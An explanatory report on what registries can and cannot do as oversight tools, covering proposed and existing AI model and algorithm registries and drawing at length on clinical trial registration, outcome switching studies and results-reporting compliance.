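# What algorithm and model registries can and cannot achieve as oversight tools

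## What is a registry, and how would one tell whether it works?

A registry is an official list of systems, studies or firms, with specified information about each. Governments keep registries of companies, chemicals, nuclear materials and medical devices, and since 2000 the United States has run a public one for clinical trials, which test treatments on people. In the past few years, governments have begun using registries for artificial intelligence. China makes companies file details of the algorithms behind services the public uses, several governments publish lists of the algorithms their own agencies run, and New York is starting a registry for developers of the most powerful AI models. Supporters hope these registries will help officials learn more about an industry they otherwise know mainly through what companies volunteer. One can test whether a registry does this, but only once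 it is clear what that registry is for.

### Registries, licences, inventories and incident reports

The economist Friedman (1962) gave the classic definition of registration in *Capitalism and Freedom*. People who engage in some activity must put their names on an official list, and the authority cannot turn away anyone willing to do so. Licensing forbids the activity without permission, which the authority grants only after judging the merits. Friedman placed certification between registration and licensing, because the state vouches for someone's skill without stopping others from practising. In most American states, for example, anyone could work as an accountant, but only those who passed the test could use the title CPA.

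The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a registry of medical devices and the firms that make or distribute them. According to the FDA's *Registration and Listing* page, firms that make or distribute devices for the American market must register every year, and most must also list what they make at each site. The search page for the database, *Establishment Registration & Device Listing*, has a note that registration "does not in any way denote approval". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a firm commits misbranding if it uses its registration to create an impression of official approval, a rule that exists because a number issued by a regulator looks much like a certificate.

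A vaccine, by contrast, needs a licence before its manufacturer may sell it. According to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), the manufacturer sends the FDA its laboratory and clinical studies and a draft label, and the FDA then conducts an extensive review and, in some cases, an inspection.

A registry lists a bad product if its form is complete and truthful, whereas a licensing authority can refuse it. A scheme's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. The US Environmental Protection Agency's "registration" of pesticides is a licence, since the agency weighs costs and benefits before approving a use. China's filing procedure (*beian*) also leans towards licensing. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, classify it as approval before market entry, because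 a company cannot lawfully launch a covered service without a filing number.

Friedman thought that registration tends to turn into licensing, because established members of a trade gain from keeping newcomers out and will press for licensing to do so. This worry has some relevance to AI. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for national registries of advanced models, recommends against attaching any licence and denies that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Yet it lists licensing schemes, tiered access to models and mandatory off-switches among the rules a registry could later support. Current American federal policy opposes mandatory licensing. Koonin, in a 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, describes a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to share models voluntarily with federal evaluators and forbids anyone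 to read it as authority for mandatory licensing.

An internal inventory is an organisation's list of its own systems. US federal agencies, for instance, must inventory the AI they use. Guha and colleagues note that Customs and Border Protection at first left out a facial recognition system that it used heavily. Nobody outside the agency was responsible for compiling the list, so its completeness depended on the agency's own diligence. When an outside body collects such lists under a common template, as the British government does for its departments, the result is a registry.

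Unlike all of these, an incident report describes one event after it has happened. Makers of medical devices, for example, must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Registries make incident reports more useful. Guha and colleagues argue that without a registry, officials may struggle to work out which system a report concerns, whether it is still in use and which developer to contact.

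### The jobs a registry may have

Pi and colleagues decline to rate the Chinese and British algorithm registers as effective or ineffective because the answer depends on what each register is supposed to do. They are right, so judging a registry requires distinguishing its different purposes.

The most basic purpose of a registry is to show the regulator who is active. According to the FDA's *Implementation of Device Registration and Listing Requirements* (2012), the agency uses its device registry to find the makers of a device in short supply, help with recalls and plan inspections. Contract manufacturers objected that listing their products duplicated what their clients had already filed. The agency answered that when something goes wrong at one factory, it needs to know every product line the factory handles. Even sparse entries can serve this purpose. Pi and colleagues traced the growth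 and concentration of China's AI industry from public entries containing little more than a name, a category and a purpose.

A registry can also help keep unapproved products off the market. Under the same FDA rule, a firm listing a device that needed clearance must enter its clearance number, so a listing without one is easy to spot. In this case the registry is used to check for a decision made in a separate process. China combines the check and the decision in one procedure.

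Most discussion of algorithm registers focuses on informing the public. In Friedman's example, every taxi driver is on a list and every cab shows its number, so a passenger who is robbed need only remember the number. But the public may see much less than the regulator holds. The FDA, for example, withholds the brand names of devices made under contract where they would reveal confidential business relationships.

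Some registries, mainly those for clinical trials, record what people plan to do so that later changes are visible. Suppose researchers test a useless drug and measure twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the researchers can choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they will usually have an apparent success to publish. If a registry entry names the primary outcome (the measurement by which the trial will judge the treatment) before the results are in, any reader can spot the switch. Viergever, Karam and colleagues (2014), in *The Quality of Registration of Clinical Trials*, count the potential to address selective reporting and publication bias among the benefits of registration, and warn that poor entries undermine these benefits. Guha and colleagues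 suggest that AI developers similarly register their tests, datasets and metrics before running the tests.

Finally, a registry can supply evidence for a legal case. McKernon and colleagues point to company registration, which names a person authorised to accept court papers, so that a claimant can find someone to sue. A filing also records what a firm told the government on a given date, and a false statement in it may itself create liability.

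These jobs have different requirements. A recall depends on the entry being current, but the firm can have first filed it late. Registering a study's primary outcome is useful only if it happens before the data come in. Some details that help an inspector may be ones a company will not let the public read.

### Four measures, and the number a registry cannot supply

Coverage is the share of those required to register that have done so. Measuring it requires knowing how many should be registered, which can't be determined from the registry alone. Counting everything that exists doesn't work either, because some of it may be exempt. Many American studies, for example, are missing from ClinicalTrials.gov because the law does not require them to register, according to the site's *ClinicalTrials.gov Background* page. Researchers therefore look for a second list to compare with the registry. *Challenges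 for funders in monitoring compliance with policies on clinical trials registration* (2020) checked which awards from the UK's Medical Research Council, a public funder, appeared in a trial registry.

A registry is timely if entries and updates arrive by the required deadlines. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* (2026) cites figures showing that, between 2019 and 2022, up to 16–18% of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were registered late, and only about half posted results in the time allowed. Entries can also become outdated. In 2025 the British register still listed a planned impact assessment for a police tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse, though the tool was on hold by then.

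Field completeness is the share of the required information that an entry contains, and it depends heavily on which fields one counts. *Compliance of clinical trial registries with the World Health Organization minimum data* (2009) reports on a sample of 610 records from 21 registries. Of these, 54.1% had complete contact details, but only 29.7% had complete entries in the key clinical and methodological fields, which readers need to judge the trial.

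Accuracy is whether an entry is true, and it takes the most work to establish. A few errors can be found within the registry itself. Pillamarapu, Mohan and Saberwal (2019), in *An analysis of deficiencies in the data of interventional drug trials*, found entries in India's trial registry that contradicted themselves. If a false entry is consistent, someone has to compare it with a source outside the registry to catch the error. Monitors of one registry for a rare muscle-wasting disease do this for a random sample of about 10% of patients at each centre (*Modifying disease registries to address the evolving field in rare diseases*, 2026). For AI, Guha and colleagues expect that some claims can be verified only through in-depth audits, which regulators may lack the staff or legal power to carry out.

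In a hypothetical case, 100 systems must register and 80 do. Of those 80, 60 have complete entries, and 45 of those 60 entries are accurate. The registry therefore has complete and accurate entries for 45 of the 100 systems.

| | Systems | Share of the 80 registered | Share of the 100 that must register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 80 | 100% | 80% |
| Every field filled in | 60 | 75% | 60% |
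| Every field filled in, and accurate | 45 | 56% | 45% |

An analyst who downloads this registry can work out that 75% of entries are complete, but can get no further. Finding that 56% are both complete and accurate requires checking entries against outside evidence, and calculating the right-hand column requires the total number of systems, 100, which is not in the file. Of all 100 systems, 60% have complete entries and 45% have entries that are both complete and accurate. Each step loses only a fifth or a quarter of the remaining systems (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45), yet fewer than half end up with an entry that a regulator could rely on. If 15 of those 45 entries were filed only after launch, an official who reviews systems before launch has 30 reliable entries to work with.

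The registry's completeness rate can even move in the wrong direction. If the 20 missing firms register with half-empty forms, the rate drops from 75% to 60%, although the regulator now knows about every system. If the regulator instead deletes the 20 incomplete entries, the rate rises to 100%, although the regulator knows less. It is also unsafe to assume that the missing 20 firms resemble the 80 on the list, since a firm with something to hide has the most reason not to register.

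### Three senses of enforcement

People who ask whether a registry "led to enforcement" may mean quite different things.

One is punishment for failing to register. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, anyone who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days, and a wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison, a fine of $250,000, or both. McKernon and colleagues propose fining AI developers a percentage of turnover, because a fixed sum could ruin a small team without deterring a large laboratory. Counting penalties may understate what a duty to register achieves. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after registration requirements were introduced.

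Regulators can also use filings to enforce other rules. The FDA uses its device registry to identify products being sold illegally, and China's 2021 policy guidance on algorithms calls for severe punishment of violations that officials discover through the filing process. In both cases, the registry gives officials a starting point for investigating offences other than a failure to file.

A registry can also have force because others act on it. Sheehan (2008), in *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting*, records that in 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a precondition for publication. The editors had no legal power over anyone, but researchers need to publish. Funders can similarly attach conditions to grants, and courts can act when an injured person sues. McKernon and colleagues want AI registries to require businesses to check that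 the advanced models they buy are registered, as American employers check a worker's right to work. They prefer this to fines, partly because it requires less work from public enforcement staff. A registry can be weak in one of these senses and effective in another, so the case studies have to look for all three.

### The three cases

The US National Library of Medicine, part of the NIH, runs the trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. According to its *ClinicalTrials.gov Background* page, Congress ordered the registry in 1997 for trials of experimental drugs against serious or life-threatening diseases, and it opened to the public in February 2000. A 2007 law extended the registration requirement to "applicable clinical trials", which are most trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and devices, except the earliest drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices.

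The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the country's algorithm filing system. Since 2022, filing has been mandatory for providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers every AI service open to the public.

Registries of frontier models (general AI models trained with more computing power than a legal threshold) have so far existed mostly as proposals. Under one by McKernon and colleagues, developers would file before releasing a model. New York State is now starting a registry. Its law singles out large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

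This report compares other registries with clinical trial registries because those are old and outsiders have audited them repeatedly. The National Library of Medicine's *ClinicalTrials.gov registered studies line graph* marks when the rules changed, including the journals' policy in 2005, the law of 2007 and a detailed federal rule in 2017, so researchers can compare behaviour before and after each change. Outside the United States, *Trends and variation in data quality and availability* (DeVito and Goldacre, 2022) examined the European Union's register, which held more than 40,000 trials.

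Clinical trials also leave records in grant awards, ethics committee files and journal articles, which outsiders can use to estimate how many trials should have been registered. An AI model that a company trains with its own money may leave no such records. The failures of trial registration are therefore good reason to expect trouble with AI registries, but its successes may have depended partly on records that AI developers do not produce.

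## What did clinical trial registration reveal that was hidden before?

Before registration, doctors judging whether a drug worked could read only the trials that someone had chosen to publish, and only the results the authors had chosen to report. A trial in which the drug failed might never be published, and a trial with mixed results could look like a success if the authors wrote mainly about the measurements that had come out well. Researchers had been asking for a public list of trials since at least the 1980s, but it took a scandal over an antidepressant to get most sponsors to use one.

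### The paroxetine case

In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) for fraud over paroxetine, sold in the United States as Paxil. The FDA had approved the drug only for adults, but doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for other patients. In 2002 they wrote about 2.1 million American prescriptions of paroxetine for children and adolescents. The New York Attorney General's *Complaint* concerns three trials, numbered 329, 377 and 701, in which GSK compared the drug with a placebo in young people with major depression.

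In study 377, paroxetine did no better than placebo on either primary outcome or any secondary one. In study 701, placebo did better than the drug on the primary outcome. Neither trial had appeared in a journal when New York sued, though some information from study 377 had been presented at a medical convention in 1999. Study 329 had more ambiguous results. GSK specified two primary and five secondary outcomes before the trial began. Paroxetine did not beat placebo on either primary outcome, but it did on three of the secondary ones and on another that GSK added to the analysis. This was the trial GSK published. According to an internal document from 1998, the company's target was "to effectively manage the dissemination of these data" to limit commercial damage. A later memo told sales staff that the drug had shown "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescent depression.

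The safety results were also concerning. GSK coded suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", together with milder events such as crying and mood swings. In study 329, it recorded emotional lability in 6.5% of patients on paroxetine and 1.1% of those on placebo.

These were allegations, and GSK called the charges unfounded. But the company itself had told regulators that the three trials "all failed to separate paroxetine from placebo overall". The FDA had held the full reports since 2002, when GSK submitted them with an application to treat obsessive compulsive disorder in children. The British regulator analysed the same trials and in June 2003 reported its committee's advice against giving the drug to depressed patients under 18. Doctors who relied on journals, however, had only study 329. A public registry would have shown them that studies 377 and 701 existed, and they could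 have looked up which two outcomes GSK had called primary in study 329.

Spitzer relied on New York's law against business fraud, which the *Wall Street Journal* called a novel approach to undisclosed research, according to KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials*. GSK settled in August. It paid the state $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of all its studies since December 2000 on its website, the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies* reported. Public Citizen's *A Policy Study of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases* recounts that researchers soon pooled the trials of Avandia, the company's diabetes drug, in GSK's results database and found a higher risk of heart attack. They could not have found this from a list of trials without results.

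### How registration spread

The United States already had a registry in 2004, but it was limited. The 1997 law covered only serious diseases, and ClinicalTrials.gov at first held mainly NIH-funded studies, according to the official timeline *History, Policies, and Laws*. The registry had no field for the primary outcome until October 2004, so even if GSK had registered study 329 at the start, the company would not have had to state its primary outcomes.

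In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced its rule against unregistered trials on behalf of eleven member journals. Its statement, *Clinical Trial Registration*, required any trial that started enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 to register at or before the start of enrolment, and gave trials already under way until 13 September 2005. The registry had to be free to the public, open to all registrants and managed by a non-profit organisation. It also had to include certain minimum information, such as the study hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the target number of patients and the funder. The editors knew of only one registry that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov. Their main stated reason for the rule was that medical practice usually changes in response to a body of studies, so hiding some of them distorts the evidence as a whole.

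*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) shows the rule's effect by comparing the registry on 20 May, before the deadline, with the registry on 11 October, four weeks after it. The number of studies rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, and the number of organisations supplying entries almost tripled, from 667 to 1,969.

A before-and-after comparison has no control group, and drug companies faced other pressures that summer. Still, two details point to the editors as a cause of the growth. Weekly registrations spiked around 13 September, and many of the new trials were ones that the federal law did not cover. Only 4% of the trials that companies had registered by May fell outside the law, compared with 45% of those they added by October. The number of trials registered by universities, foundations and similar bodies rose from 273 to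 4,825, and most of these organisations were based outside the United States. Zarin and colleagues could not calculate what share of trials was registered, because they had no count of the trials that should have been.

Some companies registered without disclosing much. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 entries for drug trials used terms such as "investigational drug" instead of naming a specific drug. By October only one of 184 did so. Companies still often skipped the primary outcome field, which was optional for them. Zarin and colleagues found it blank in 24% of the 2,670 trials that companies added over the summer. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials, while Novartis did so for 8 of 239. Of the fields that the ten largest companies did complete, 17% were vague. The editors could make companies register, but companies could still decide how much to reveal when nobody checked the form.

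*Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton et al., 2007) reported that by April 2007 the registry held more than 40,000 trials and was gaining over 200 a week. In it, the editors widened the registration rule to include the earliest safety trials from July 2008, and repeated that an entry with missing or uninformative fields did not satisfy the rule.

Congress then made much of this compulsory. The registry chapter of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, *FDAAA Title VIII-Public Law 110-85* (2007), expanded the duty to register, made primary and secondary outcomes required items, and required sponsors to submit results as well as plans. The results database opened in September 2008, and adverse event reports became compulsory a year later.

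### What an entry contains, and how its history exposes a change

Suppose a company wants to test a new heart drug on 1,000 patients. The federal rule *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) requires it to register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, unless it hands that duty to the lead investigator as the trial's "responsible party". Journal editors want the trial registered before anyone enrols. The company enters the trial's design, the drug's name, who may take part, how many patients it plans to enrol and when it expects to finish. It also enters the primary outcome, such as death within 180 days of starting treatment. The time limit is part of the outcome because a drug that looks good at 90 days can look useless at 180.

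Staff at the National Library of Medicine review the form for completeness and internal consistency, and the trial then receives a permanent number. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the entry usually becomes public two to five business days after the company releases it. But the NIH normally withholds the entry for a device trial from the public until the FDA has cleared or approved the device.

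While the trial runs, the company must update its entry at least once a year if anything has changed, and within 30 days if recruitment opens or closes. It must generally post results within a year of the last patient's final examination for the primary outcome, or later if it is still seeking approval for the product. Many sponsors miss this deadline. The results must include a table describing the patients in each group, including how many dropped out, and another giving the result for every primary and secondary outcome, with statistical tests.

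The entry is useful against switched outcomes because the company cannot erase its earlier answers. Congress required that updates leave the original information on outcomes in place, that users be able to track each change, and that the results table link to the history of the outcomes. Since June 2024, readers have been able to compare two versions of an entry side by side, according to the site's *News and Updates* page.

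Suppose a company registers a trial on 1 March and enrols its first patient on 10 March. Two years later the last patient has the final examination. In June the company changes the registered primary outcome to "death or hospital admission within 90 days", and in December it publishes an article reporting success on that measure. The article matches the current registry entry, but the registry also keeps the March version and the date of the edit, which show that the company changed the outcome after the data were complete. The company may have had a good scientific reason, but it now has to explain the change.

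The method fails if the first version is late. ClinicalTrials.gov accepts entries at any time, even after a trial has ended, and a company that registers late leaves no earlier version to find. If it registers after the trial ends, a reader can see only that the registration date is later than the completion date. The method also fails if the original outcome is so vague (such as "cardiac health") that almost any result would fit it. Guha and colleagues suggest that AI developers register their tests before running them, which would have the same two problems.

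### How often published outcomes differ from registered ones

Once enough registry entries listed outcomes, researchers could count how often trials switched them. In 2009, Mathieu and colleagues published one of the best-known counts in *JAMA*. They compared registry entries with published articles for 147 trials that had been registered before they ended, with a clearly stated primary outcome. They found a discrepancy in the primary outcome in 46 of the trials (31.3%), a figure repeated in a recent review, *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026).

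Later work suggests that this was typical. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies of this kind and found that the median share of trials with a changed primary outcome was also 31%, with the middle half of the studies between 17% and 45%. Eight of the studies looked at the direction of the changes, and in half of the trials they examined, the switch favoured a statistically significant result. Jones and colleagues thought this was an underestimate, because researchers often could not see all the outcomes a trial had measured.

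These percentages leave out trials that had no usable registration to compare with the article. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) started with 559 published trials. Four were never registered, 92 (16.5%) were registered after the study was complete, and 74 (13.2%) had entries with a missing or unclear primary outcome. That left 389 trials, of which 130 (33.4%) had changed at least one primary outcome. So 259 of the 559 trials (46%) had both a usable advance record and an article that reported the same primary outcomes.

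The changes vary in seriousness. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials (26.7%) published in journals on gut and liver disease. In 32 of these, the time of measurement differed from the registry entry. In 21 the article left out a registered primary outcome, and in 13 it promoted a secondary outcome to primary. Only four introduced an entirely new primary outcome. A shift from 12 weeks to 14 may be innocent, but a promoted secondary outcome is what one would expect from authors looking for a positive result.

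The latest studies find the same kinds of problem but provide less evidence on whether it is shrinking. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) extended the comparison to patient and design details in 258 trials, but the articles date from 2009 to 2020. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) also reports inconsistencies and selective reporting, and warns that writers of treatment guidelines may not know which of two conflicting records to trust. The review cites a study of stroke trials in which articles with negative findings tended to omit outcomes, while those with positive findings tended to add them. Late registration also persists, as the earlier figures for NIH-funded trials show. Because the studies cover different specialties and use different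 definitions, the fall from 31% in 2009 to 27% in 2024 is poor evidence of improvement.

### COMPare and the journals' replies

All of these counts looked back at old articles. A team at Oxford asked what would happen if someone reported each switch to the journal at once. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol (the full written plan) dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry if there was none. They then searched the article for every planned outcome. CONSORT, a reporting standard that all five journals were listed as endorsing, allows authors to change outcomes if the article discloses and explains the change, and the team counted any disclosed change as correct.

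They found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%) and sent the journals a correction letter about each. The 87% is not comparable with Mathieu's 31% because it includes secondary outcomes and unplanned additions. The articles contained 365 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new, more than five per trial. Reporting of primary outcomes was better, as the table shows, although 13 trials (19%) still omitted at least one entirely.

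| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 20 | 0 |
| All five | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 58 | 23 |

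The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *BMJ* and *Annals* put all the letters they received online within a day, and the *BMJ* formally corrected one article. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter.

The editors' replies are perhaps more revealing than the counts. The *New England Journal of Medicine* answered that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and the protocol, a task that had taken Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *JAMA* regarded inaccurate entries as mainly a matter for the people who oversee registries. Both journals said they lacked space to report all the planned outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned ones they printed. *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", but the complaint was that papers had changed outcomes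 without saying so.

*Annals* had a better argument when it objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date and that registries do not check them against the protocol. Goldacre and colleagues found one trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* (2018) found that 13% of the trials it compared had registered outcomes too loosely to tell whether the article matched. But unreliable entries are a reason for journals to demand better ones before publication. Four of these five journals had signed the 2004 statement, which asked for definitions of the outcomes in every entry. Eleven years later they were enforcing registration but not consistently checking articles against the entries. Registration made it possible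 to detect switched outcomes, but someone still had to spend hours comparing articles with their entries.

### Did registration change what trials found?

If registration stops researchers from choosing their outcome after seeing the results, fewer trials should report success. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this drop in large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded between 1970 and 2012 by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH. Each trial had direct costs above $500,000 a year. Few trials of that size go unpublished, so unpublished failures should not distort the comparison much. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials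 were registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones were.

Kaplan and Irvin wrote that their design allows no causal inference, though people often cite this result as proof that registration works. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so the study cannot separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one rival explanation, that later trials compared drugs with effective alternatives instead of placebo, because the share using placebo hardly changed (60% and 64%). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

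Their own list of trials raises a more serious difficulty for this explanation. Going by the year of first funding, 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so they cannot have been registered there before they started, and only one of them found a benefit. Eleven of the 25 were published by 2003, when the registry did not yet have a field for the primary outcome, and ten of those found no benefit. Most of the fall therefore happened before the registry could have bound researchers to a primary outcome, as the explanation requires. The type of outcome changed as well. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, while most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder to improve.

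Other evidence also suggests that large trials often find no significant benefit, whatever the registration rules. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) found that null results in fertility trials in leading journals rose from 3 of 5 in 2010–2015 to 9 of 12 in 2021–2025, long after registration had become normal. Those numbers are tiny, but the trials also became much larger over the period, which may partly explain the rise.

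One finding by Kaplan and Irvin does support naming outcomes in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to pick their outcome afterward, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) might have claimed success, almost exactly the earlier rate. The registry cannot show whether the earlier investigators did pick this way, because those who registered at all did so after publishing their results.

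## How did researchers measure whether trial sponsors complied?

American law has required sponsors to post the results of many drug and device trials since 2008, but the government publishes no running count of how many comply. The Bennett Institute at Oxford University keeps one on its website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, whose front page still gave the lack of an official count as the site's reason for existing in November 2026. Academics have had to calculate compliance rates from copies of the registry. The compliance rate is the share of trials with results due that posted them on time. Anyone can see whether a registry entry has results, but working out whether the law required them, and by what date, takes much more effort.

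### One trial, step by step

Suppose a company tests a new asthma drug on patients in Ohio. The last patient is examined for the primary outcome on 1 March 2024. That date is called the primary completion date in the registry.

The researcher has to establish that the law covers the trial. The trial must test an FDA-regulated product beyond the earliest phase and have a link to the United States. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), that link can be a US hospital, an FDA application to study the product, or a product made in the US and exported for the trial. The Ohio patients establish the link in this trial.

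The results are due a year after primary completion, on 1 March 2025. The company could have delayed the deadline by up to two years by certifying before that date that the drug was still unapproved, but it did not. The results appear on 1 September 2025, 184 days late.

This trial affects the compliance rate differently depending on when a researcher downloads the registry data. On 1 February 2025 it is left out of the calculation because its results are not yet due. On 1 June it counts as due and unreported, and from 1 September it counts as reported late. Researchers therefore publish two rates, one for trials that reported by the deadline and one for trials that have reported at all. The second rate can rise for years as sponsors post overdue results, even if no sponsor is getting faster at reporting.

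### Where each step can go wrong

The National Library of Medicine knows which trials the 2007 law (FDAAA) covers but does not publish the list, according to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*. Outsiders have to infer coverage from the registry's public fields, which contain most of the information they need for trials that began after the federal rule took effect on 18 January 2017. Trials that began before that date and ended after it have less complete entries, so the rule uses a looser test to identify these "probable" applicable clinical trials.

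For reasons of commercial confidentiality, the registry does not show whether a trial runs under an FDA application to study the product. If the asthma trial had taken place only in Poland with a drug made in Germany, that information alone would have decided whether American law applied. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, left such trials out to avoid wrongly accusing sponsors. The FDA also considers protocols, study reports and registry information that is not yet public, according to Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, an article with several FDA authors.

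Misjudging which trials the law covers can outweigh every other error in a compliance estimate, because most registered trials are exempt. Califf and colleagues report a preliminary FDA estimate that fewer than 15% of the studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 were covered. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities* reports that in October 2020 the universities had 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that had ended more than 395 days earlier and had no results there. The universities did very poorly against the World Health Organization's advice that all trials should report, but the tracker the paper used counted only four of these trials as violations of American law. Four may be too low, because the tracker's data did not reflect a February 2020 federal court ruling that extended the law to trials from 2007 to 2017.

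The due date is calculated from a date that the sponsor enters. If the company had entered only "March 2024", DeVito and colleagues would have assumed the last day of the month, and the results would be 154 days late instead of 184. They excluded trials whose dates were too incomplete or inconsistent to use. This is fair to each sponsor but may make the overall compliance rate look better than it was. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* found that trials led by NIH bodies were more likely to lack required fields, and government trials also had the worst record of posting results on time.

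Sponsors can also leave a finished trial marked as ongoing. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some do this on purpose to avoid disclosing results. The American rules make this harder because the deadline runs from the expected completion date if the sponsor has not entered an actual one. The Bennett Institute therefore ignores a trial's status unless the sponsor withdrew it before enrolling anyone. A sponsor that kept postponing the expected date could still avoid being counted. Entries can also become outdated without any intent to deceive. *Reliability of Trial Information Across Registries for Trials With Multiple Registrations* found that the status matched in only 90 (46%) of 197 trials with entries in more than one registry.

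When a sponsor has an extension for posting results, the public entry does not show exactly what kind, so the Bennett Institute assumes that every extension lasts the full two years. Suppose the asthma company had certified a delay and the FDA had then approved the drug on 1 June 2025. The results would have been due 30 days after approval, on 1 July, and posting them on 1 September would have been 62 days late. The institute's tracker would have used a due date in 2027 and recorded the trial as on time.

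Checking whether a sponsor reported results is simpler. The legal deadline applies to when the sponsor submits results. Staff then review them before they become public, so DeVito and colleagues counted results still under review as reported. The Bennett Institute waits 30 days past the deadline before it calls a trial overdue.

A journal article does not count as compliance, because the law requires results in the registry's own tables, where readers can find them and authors have less room to choose what to report. Sponsors sometimes resent this rule, and counting articles does make reporting look more complete. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017, including many that the law may not have covered. It found that 46% had results in a registry and 69% had a journal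 article. Within five years, 81% had published results in some form. A sponsor that fails the legal test therefore may not have hidden its results, although readers have to search for them.

### The American studies, 2015 and 2020

Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015) made the first large count in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*. Using an algorithm built with advice from the National Library of Medicine, they identified 13,327 "highly likely" applicable clinical trials that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Of these, 13.4% had reported results within 12 months of ending, and 38.3% had reported by the end of the five-year study period.

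DeVito and colleagues think this list was wrong, though understandably so. The registry still lacked some of the necessary fields, and the government had not yet written the rule that settled which trials were covered, so the list included trials whose sponsors had no duty to report. This probably lowered the measured compliance rate, since those sponsors had less reason to post results.

Researchers could measure compliance better under the 2017 rule. The first trials it covered were due to report results in January 2018, and from March 2018 DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole registry at least 15 times a month. Their main analysis used the copy from 16 September 2019, which held 316,342 trials. They removed 294,817 that the law did not cover, 16,650 that were not yet due and 666 with certified delays. That left 4,209 trials, about one in 75 of those on the registry.

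Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%) of the 4,209 trials and late for another 964, so 63.8% had reported in total. They had submitted nothing for the other 1,523. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allows. The on-time rate had been flat since July 2018.

About four in five of the 4,209 trials were "probable" trials, identified by a looser test that could have distorted the results. When DeVito and colleagues reran their analysis on the 883 trials that met the newer criteria, only one of their findings about which sponsors reported changed substantially.

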